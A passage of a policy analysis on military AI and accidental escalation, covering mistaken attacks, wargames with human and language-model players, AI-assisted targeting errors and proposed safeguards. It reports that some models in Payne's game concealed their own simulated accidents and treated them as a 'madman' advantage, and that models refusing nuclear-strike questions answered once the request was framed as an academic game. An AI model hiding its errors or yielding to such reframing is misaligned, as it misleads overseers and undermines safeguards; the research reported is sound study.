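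Horowitz thinks it is especially hard to signal that something was an accident when software is involved, because outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a system has. Investigators can examine a wrecked missile's serial number and flight path. But if state A bombs state C's tracking station, C can see the crater but cannot tell whether a classifier mislabelled the building or an officer ordered the strike. A could release the system's logs, but C would have to trust that nobody had edited them, and A would show its enemies how its targeting works.

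The excuse is also unconvincing by itself, because a government that had bombed the station on purpose would say the same. A could make its claim more believable by taking steps that a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as paying compensation quickly, letting C's engineers inspect the system, or suspending its use. Suspension would be the most convincing step and the hardest, because it would slow A's war effort. If A resumed using the same software a week later, C would have reason to doubt that anything had been fixed.

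An explanation can be useful even to a government that doubts it, though, because it lets the government back down without looking weak. China never accepted the American account of the Belgrade bombing, yet it took compensation, and in November 1999 the two governments agreed on the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization. A machine fault might work well as such an explanation. C's leaders could tell an angry public that A had been reckless with its software and demand compensation, without accusing A of murdering their engineers. Surveys have begun to measure how the public assigns blame for AI accidents, but a government that wants to end a crisis may choose the explanation that suits it.

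A's admission that it had let a machine choose the target could instead give C a strong reason to join the war, if C had been looking for one.

### How much comfort the record offers

The six cases are reassuring partly because of how people remember mistaken attacks. An attack that no war follows becomes known as an accident that did not cause a war, but when war does follow, historians usually attribute it to deeper causes.

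On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. Their crews had misread radar and sonar signals at night and in bad weather. The commander on the scene soon cabled his doubts and advised a full review before any further action. President Johnson nevertheless ordered air strikes that day, and within three days Congress had given him wide authority to use force in Vietnam. Pottinger and Turpin could reasonably call this a pretext, since Johnson's officials had already been considering attacks on the North. But the false report determined when the bombing started and made it much easier to win votes for it. An error by a targeting or warning system could have the same effect on a government that was leaning towards escalation but still undecided.

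The problem is worse for nuclear war, because a full-scale one might leave nobody to study it. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has tried to estimate the yearly risk of such a war to the nearest power of ten, considers 10 per cent almost surely too high. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 70 years would be about one in 1,600. The chance would be about 49 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 per cent, and about 93 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. Seventy years without a full-scale nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but it does little to show whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

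Near misses can add some of the missing evidence. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small faults combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more close calls than he had expected.

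During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other airfields. The alarm at one in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already in their planes when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights to stop them.

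Lin-Greenberg cites the same crisis as evidence that leaders show restraint. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, instead considers organisational malfunction as a possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war, because many layers of the American and Soviet militaries could act on their own. Both can be right, since Kennedy did show restraint after the loss of the spy plane but had no part in stopping those fighters.

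The fighters did stop, and an optimist can argue that a system which catches its mistakes is working. The strength of that argument depends on how many safeguards were left. The bear incident was never very dangerous if the pilots would have needed three more approvals before firing a weapon, but if everything depended on one officer reaching the runway, luck prevented something worse. The same question applies to the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded because of a chatbot's error. Horowitz makes a similar distinction about AI in nuclear forces: people who think the world survived the Cold War through luck should regard adding AI as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training can think the risk manageable.

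Mistaken attacks can also do serious harm without starting a war. The six mistakes killed 740 people. The attack on the Korean airliner deepened the hostility in which NATO held its Able Archer 83 exercise two months later. After the embassy bombing in Belgrade, China cut off military contacts that might have helped in the next crisis, in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. Some American intelligence officials suspected that Iran had avenged its airliner by sponsoring the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. A court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and Libya accepted responsibility, but the suspicion was plausible because Iran had a motive and could have acted without starting a war.

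## What wargames and experiments show

None of the six mistaken attacks between 1983 and 2022 involved modern AI. Researchers cannot stage a real crisis to see how leaders would respond to an attack that did, so they run wargames in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Some players are officials and officers, and many are now language models.

### Crewed and uncrewed forces

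*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND gave human players large numbers of autonomous systems in a future conflict in East Asia. The American and Japanese side left decisions mainly to people but sent mostly uncrewed vehicles into danger, while China left more decisions to AI and still relied on crewed ships. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published a move-by-move account of the game.

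China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines to attack shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died yet, so these attacks may have seemed low-risk to China. Its opponents decided they would not tolerate more attacks and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

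RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Japanese account, though, people took the step that caused the first deaths, after several rounds of provocation. The blockade resembles a limited operation that an opponent misreads as the start of something larger, except that the Americans thought it was pointless. Nobody in the account hit a wrong target. RAND called the report exploratory, and the account doesn't describe a second game with ordinary weapons for comparison, so the same players might have escalated without AI.

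Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. During an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, the Japanese and American side made its ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. In a real crisis, China might not have noticed the change.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) compared how groups of national security professionals responded in a simulated crisis when an adversary shot down one of their drones or one of their crewed aircraft. The rest of the scenario stayed the same. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, and Lin-Greenberg checked the findings with a survey experiment. He argued in War on the Rocks, a US defence site, that using drones can therefore make a crisis more stable.

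This result fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

Governments are also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into a dispute, as Lin-Greenberg says in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. This could cancel out the benefit of a lower risk of retaliation for each aircraft lost. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft leads to retaliation 40 per cent of the time and losing a drone does so 10 per cent of the time. If a government loses five drones where it would have lost one crewed aircraft, the chance of at least one retaliation is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

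These experiments bear on strategically significant targets. A drone and a piloted aircraft may do the same job, but the piloted one matters more to its owner than its battlefield value suggests. The experiments are less relevant to attacks carried out by drones, because a state whose tracking station is bombed would lose the engineers there whether or not the attacking aircraft had a crew.

### When an AI weapon misfires

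Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came close to testing how people react to an AI accident. They divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where many small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Whatever a team recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia.

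The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no significant difference to what the human teams recommended. This is discouraging, because people would ideally put tighter limits on an inaccurate weapon. But with only 48 teams, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Teams did respond differently depending on whether China, after the misfire, sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

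Of these studies, this experiment on accidental escalation comes closest to examining a strike on the wrong target. But every team played the side that had caused the accident, and none played China. No team was told that a person had caused the same casualties. The results therefore cannot show whether a victim would be more or less forgiving if the attacker blamed its software rather than a person.

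Researchers could test that by giving officials the same report of an attack on C's tracking station and changing only the explanation. One group would read that an officer had made a mistake, another that software had mislabelled the building, and a third that A had offered no explanation. Half of each group could also read that A had offered compensation, which would help separate the effect of the explanation from that of the compensation.

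A survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggested that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over carrying them out. A government might then want to advertise how little control it has, which would make any later malfunction more frightening to its rivals.

### The first games with language models

According to research cited by Lamparth and colleagues, when the US military tried replacing people with computer models in earlier wargames, play became more "rational" but nuclear weapons were used more. Rivera and colleagues (2024) later had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described the escalation as difficult to predict in its policy brief on the study.

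Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan game as their teams of human experts, with 80 simulated games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models matched them less closely, GPT-4 on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results, which is a concern for anyone using such a model to predict how a particular leader would react.

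### What the 95 per cent figure counts

The best-known recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

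On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced its own. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns, while the scenarios in the other 12 set deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
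|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least "tactical use" | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The New York Post called the models "bloodthirsty", and AI Frontiers described them as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. Payne reported that both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21, and also that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. Both results can be true, but they are percentages of games, not of the decisions the models made.

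The second count also includes some threats. Payne gave each action a score, which the models could not see, and classed every action scoring 450 or more as tactical nuclear use or worse. Two of these actions are threats to destroy cities. The models made such threats three times when neither side had used a nuclear weapon, so the 95 per cent may include some games in which no nuclear weapon went off.

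The share of decisions at or above the 450 line was much smaller, between 4 and 11 per cent. With two players and 329 turns, the models made about 650 decisions. Payne lists 28 at or above the line that had a following turn, and the final turns of 21 games could add at most 42 more. Nuclear use was still far more common in the games than it has been in the world since 1945. The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

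GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that had tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it very cautious, and might then have used it in a headquarters where most decisions have a deadline.

### Accidents inside the game

Payne's software sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a model's chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. This could happen only when the model chose nuclear signalling or something stronger. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the model's estimate of the risk of miscalculation. At 10 per cent per action, two players who each chose such actions for ten turns would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. Most of the games had one, which is unsurprising given these settings, and the frequency is not evidence of how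 often real systems fail.

The models' reactions are more informative than the number of accidents. Some kept quiet about their own accidents and also considered how to use them to their advantage. After one such accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window. A model drafting a government's messages after a stray missile might similarly treat leaving the other side unsure as an advantage.

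Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. In one, the model chose several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area, but the software turned them into an attack on cities. Neither accident involved a misidentified target.

On a scale where all-out conventional war scored 100, Gemini's predictions of its opponents' moves were on average 55 points too severe, and GPT-5.2's were 43 points too mild. Claude's average error was close to zero, although its individual forecasts could be far off. If B's leaders asked a model whether the loss of twelve radars was part of a limited operation or the start of a larger attack, the answer might depend on which company's model they used.

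### Whether the models or the rules cause escalation

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive. Refusing to make concessions may therefore have been a sensible strategy under the rules, which had no penalty for millions of simulated deaths.

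*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that a wargame's rules may matter a great deal to whether AI players escalate. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let them set their own goals. The states avoided war, and avoided it again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then ordered that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict escalated to nuclear strikes.

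League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. Their suspicion, if correct, is only partly reassuring, because armed forces give their staffs objectives, so the version that ended in nuclear strikes may be the most realistic.

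Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the training text is a more likely cause. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and discuss their doubts in private, where models can't be trained on them. This explanation is plausible, but it is incomplete if a change of objective is enough to make the same models escalate.

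Other simulations have shown less escalation. In those described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the models usually kept nuclear use limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

### A larger test with newer models

The largest of these tests is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published in August 2026. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose from five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons.

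Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. The models chose either a threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, with Baidu's ERNIE the lowest and GLM the highest, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent comes from counting individual answers here and whole games there. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, it would use them at least once in about 47 per cent of such games. The rest could come from Payne's rules, the deadlines, the different models or the presence of an opponent. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions, so the model was never responding to a rival's last move.

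The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that advice, but if five officers each ask once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

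The country being advised affected the models' answers more than added sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The added sentences increased the rate by up to 8 percentage points, and for most models the increase was not significant. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real differences in doctrine. But if American analysts used such a model to predict North Korea's reaction to a limited strike, the model's tendency to choose nuclear options for North Korea could affect whether they expected a nuclear threat.

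*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a contest between two invented nations, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Every model faced the same events, with only the language of the prompt changed. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researcher presented the exercise as an academic game. Refusals are therefore weak protection if an ordinary planning exercise can get round them.

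### From playing leaders to advising them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to hand those decisions to a language model. The nuclear results therefore do not describe a planned use of AI and are a poor basis for estimating the chance of nuclear war.

The players also risk nothing, though the same is true of people in wargames. League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action in a way that real life does not. Comparisons within a game are more trustworthy than the overall amount of violence, because the groups being compared share the same artificial conditions. The difference Lin-Greenberg found between drones and crewed aircraft is therefore better evidence than how often his players retaliated. Similarly, the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2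 is more useful than the 95 per cent figure.

The results shift with the wording of the prompt, which is a problem for researchers trying to measure a model's general character but a weaker reason to dismiss the results for military use. Military staff will also write prompts in different ways and under different deadlines, and few will ask the same question five times, so the instability is part of what they need to know.

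Armed forces already use language models to summarise intelligence, and AI systems propose targets. Two exercises at George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI) resemble this advisory work more closely than Payne's games do. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI council produced long lists of recommendations that covered nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation and public communications. The human council concentrated on a few urgent problems and made major decisions about them. A long list is more likely to include a warning that a radar has a nuclear role, but a tired commander may not read far enough to see it.

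NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about an Arctic conflict in which AI played Russia against human players from NATO countries. Such games could affect how officers interpret a real attack. If the AI playing Russia always follows a strike on radars with an invasion, the players may learn to expect one. League and Dawson saw a crude example of this in their own Napoleonic games, where the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened.

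None of these experiments tested whether a model would put the wrong object on a target list, or fail to notice that a correctly labelled radar mattered to a nuclear force. They provide more evidence about how limited operations get misread, but mostly from models that chose the response themselves. A more direct test would give officers the radar tracks and intercepted messages from A's raid on the twelve sites, some as raw reports and others as a model's summary. If the officers who read the summary were much more likely to expect a larger attack, the model would have raised the risk of war without recommending anything.

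## Safeguards, matched to the failure each addresses

No safeguard covers all three ways that A's raid on the twelve radar sites could go wrong, so it makes sense to judge each one by the failure it addresses and by what the force adopting it gives up.

### Keeping wrong targets off the list

Testing can catch a classifier's mistakes before a war if the test pictures resemble the ones it will have to classify during the war. The rarer the mistakes need to be, the more testing is needed. If a system gets 299 independent cases right in a row, its testers can be 95 per cent confident that it errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Showing an error rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 correct cases in a row, or about 30,000 in total to show it separately for each of ten combinations of weather, terrain and sensor. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for every case. Much of this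 work has to be repeated when the developers update the model, and the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 sets a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

A perfect classifier might not have prevented the strike on the Minab school, because the known fault was an outdated record. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that record without checking it against current imagery, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. Expiry dates on records would force such a check. Each record would show when someone last confirmed the building's use, and the software would block the record if that confirmation was too old.

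Suppose a force keeps 10,000 target records, 2 per cent of the sites change use each year, and an analyst needs two hours to recheck each record.

| Maximum age of a record | Chance that a record at the limit is wrong | Rechecks per day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 13% | 4 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2% | 27 | 7 |
| 90 days | 0.5% | 111 | 28 |

Even the strictest limit would need far fewer people than the roughly 166 the Pentagon once hired to reduce civilian harm. But it would achieve little if analysts confirmed only that the building was still standing, or if commanders could override the block themselves, as they reportedly bypassed warnings before the Iran war. Restricting overrides to a named senior officer would at least let investigators know whom to question about one.

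Independent confirmation requires a second source that does not depend on the first. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that in the usual American practice, people review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that seem odd for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. This works badly when a target's record is outdated, because reviewers have little reason to find the target odd. Comparing the images for every fixed target would avoid this problem.

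American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, to check the underlying intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether CENTCOM used vetting before the war, and that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies. An enemy could abuse that check by labelling a missile depot as a school on a public map, so a person should review any mismatch before the target is removed. For a mobile launcher, a second source may arrive too late, so a force that insists on one will let some launchers escape.

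Labels on AI-written intelligence address the problem in the Chinese ship case, where a chatbot's mistake circulated as an ordinary report. A useful label would name the model, link each claim to its source document, and record whether a person had opened that document. Adding one would take little extra work, and American intelligence agencies already expect analysts to cite sources in finished reports. Officers will stop noticing the words "AI-assisted" if most reports soon carry them, but a specific warning such as "Nobody has checked the cargo manifest" would be harder to ignore.

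### What changed in Maven after Minab

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

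These changes closely fit the Minab error. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the checks miss. The Pentagon could estimate that by planting known errors in target files.

Maven also cannot correct the official intelligence databases. The Decoder reports that the main one dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes it from the day's target list, the false record will remain for the next planner unless someone also corrects it in the database. Some defence officials still fear another strike like the one in Minab.

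The new checks could even encourage overreliance on Maven, because now that it sometimes flags stale intelligence, staff have more reason to trust it when it gives no warning. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often understand this differently. Giving each record a named owner would make that responsibility harder to overlook.

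Hudson (2026) also points out, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could keep one fault from causing a second mistaken strike, which the victim would find much harder to accept as an accident. But Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so suspending it would have nearly stopped the air campaign. A commander would be more likely to accept a narrower pause, covering only targets that rely on the same database as the mistaken strike or on records of a similar age.

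### Sparing targets that matter beyond the battlefield

An attacker can unilaterally add nuclear-linked sites to its restricted-target list. Large warning radars and submarine transmitters are easy to list because their locations are public, and restricting them has almost no drawback unless a commander wants to strike one.

India and Pakistan have gone further by exchanging lists of their nuclear installations, which a 1988 agreement bars each from attacking. They have done this every 1 January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after their four-day conflict. The agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not air bases or military headquarters as such. It therefore gave no clear protection to Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's nuclear planners, when India struck the base in May 2025. Neither country would readily hand over a list of its warhead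 stores.

Geographic limits can protect objects that the attacker does not know about. If the attacker forbids strikes within 20 kilometres of a suspected warhead store, it will also spare any hidden command post inside that circle. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to attack only within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask an operator if they can't. A drone can still break the limit if the enemy feeds it false navigation signals. The limit also gives the enemy a refuge, as bases in Manchuria did for Chinese pilots in the Korean War.

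A force can require more senior approval for strikes on objects that are sensitive but not off limits. The United States' sensitive target approval and review procedure can refer a proposed strike to the defence secretary or the president. These reviews take up senior officials' time. In the earlier example, a language model flagged about 50 of every 1,000 proposed targets as possibly significant. At 15 minutes each, one official would need twelve and a half hours a day to review them. Specialists would have to reduce the 50 to perhaps five. They would also have to explain the risk, because a defence secretary is no more likely than a colonel to know what a particular radar does.

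American policy has moved the other way. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration had lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of people and objects that forces may attack.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could reject any strike plan that included a known warning radar, even if a hurried commander had approved it. But it could not recognise a radar whose nuclear role the adversary had kept secret.

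### Helping an adversary recognise a limited operation

Confidence-building measures are arrangements between rivals, such as hotlines and notification rules, meant to prevent misunderstanding. They work best for activities that neither side needs to hide. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, for example, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan. Advance notice would not suit a surprise raid such as A's.

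A hotline lets the attacker explain a strike afterwards. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council announced it in nearly identical sentences, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said China's one-page statement gave few details.

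The published sentences don't define "incident", which could mean a cyberattack by an AI model, a drone that fires by mistake or a false intelligence report. Who answers the call also matters, since a diplomat cannot stop a missile battery. In the Chinese ship case, American officers could have used such a channel to ask Beijing about the cargo, though asking might have alerted the crew. The channel would probably help more with accidents than with a misread raid, when B would have little reason to believe A's assurances.

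A pause is more convincing than a phone call because the attacker gives something up by pausing. Suppose A stops for 12 hours after destroying the radars. Before the pause, B's leaders put the chance of a major attack at 31 per cent. If they think A would pause in 70 per cent of limited operations but only 10 per cent of major attacks, the pause will lower their estimate to about 6 per cent. If they suspect that A would pause in half of its major attacks to lull them, the estimate will fall only to about 24 per cent, just below the 25 per cent at which B strikes first in that example.

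In either case, B has to wait 12 hours to learn anything. At 31 per cent it would already prefer to strike, so the pause may come too late to help. B is more likely to wait if its important forces can survive another attack, and A can make waiting more likely by not attacking them. A could also restrict the raid in ways B can see at once, for instance by using only short-range weapons near the coast. But the restriction has to hold, and India's first limit in May 2025 lasted only about a day.

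### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

American and Soviet warships harassed each other so often in the 1960s that some collided. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to discuss incidents. The agreement was easier to accept because it did not limit the size of either fleet, but it did not cover submerged submarines.

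CNAS proposed a version for autonomous systems in 2021, and Horowitz, who co-wrote that proposal, argued for it again in 2026. States would share information before sending autonomous craft into disputed areas, follow common rules when those craft met, and set up a military hotline for questions. They might also use lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous each craft was.

One possible rule allows an autonomous craft to fire only after someone has fired at it. Under this rule, A's drone in the flash-war example would not have fired, and the exchange would not have started that way. If both sides follow the rule, neither fires first unless a faulty sensor registers something harmless as an attack.

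The main advantage is that B would not need to read the drone's software, since, as CNAS points out, other states can see how a drone behaves even if they cannot inspect its code. But a marking that shows the level of autonomy would be easy to fake, and Horowitz accepts that some uncertainty about autonomy will always remain.

States may also break the rules when obeying them becomes dangerous. Under the old law of the sea, a warship was supposed to stop a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines in the First World War could not safely surface to do this, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. China and the United States signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents. Horowitz expects an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems to work best in peacetime, and thinks the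 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

The agreement might still be worth making for a modest benefit, because its drawbacks are small. The main one is that a government that explains how its drones behave may reveal their weaknesses or help a rival build better ones. The idea has had at least some support in China, where in 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo recommended measures based on the 1972 agreement. The new US-China incident channel could serve as the agreement's hotline. The agreement might prevent the drone battle over the strait that led A to order its raid on B's radars, though it would not make the raid itself any easier to interpret.

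### The rules at the end of 2026

Few of these safeguards are binding, and the rules on nuclear weapons are clearer than the rules on conventional strikes.

| Rule or agreement | Main content | Legal force | Effect on conventional strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Testing, senior review and human judgment for autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy | Covers autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems |
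| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing, training and the ability to switch systems off | Voluntary | Covers military AI in general |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | None from the nuclear pledge |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 US defence act | AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards, including positive human action to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in US law | None |
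| AI Acceleration Strategy, January 2026 | Faster adoption of AI | Pentagon policy | Favours speed |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Communication about AI incidents | Political agreement | Possible help after an accident |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Known from officials' remarks | Unclear |

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days. A decision-support system such as Maven does not need this review because it is not a weapon.

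The January 2026 strategy, by contrast, treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore waive testing rules that exist only as Pentagon policy. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and skills in military AI, and that neither had passed by late November.

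Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia have not. Support for such promises has since weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a further set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

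The newest promise is broader but vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

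Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover far more than major operations. A's raid would meet either wording because a commander approved every strike.

The nuclear rules would affect that raid even less, because Section 1638 and the nuclear pledge in the Biden-Xi statement both concern the use of nuclear weapons. A could destroy B's warning radar without breaking either. Such rules might help later by ensuring that a person in B decides whether to retaliate, but that person would have to decide without the radar. Kimball calls the human-control principle necessary but insufficient, and warns that AI-enabled conventional attacks on nuclear infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation. He cites India's 2025 strikes as an example, though nobody has shown that AI chose those targets.

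Talks about nuclear risk may resume. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to *البيت الأبيض* ("The White House"), a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The US government did not publish the agreed document.

### Verification, speed and hiding places

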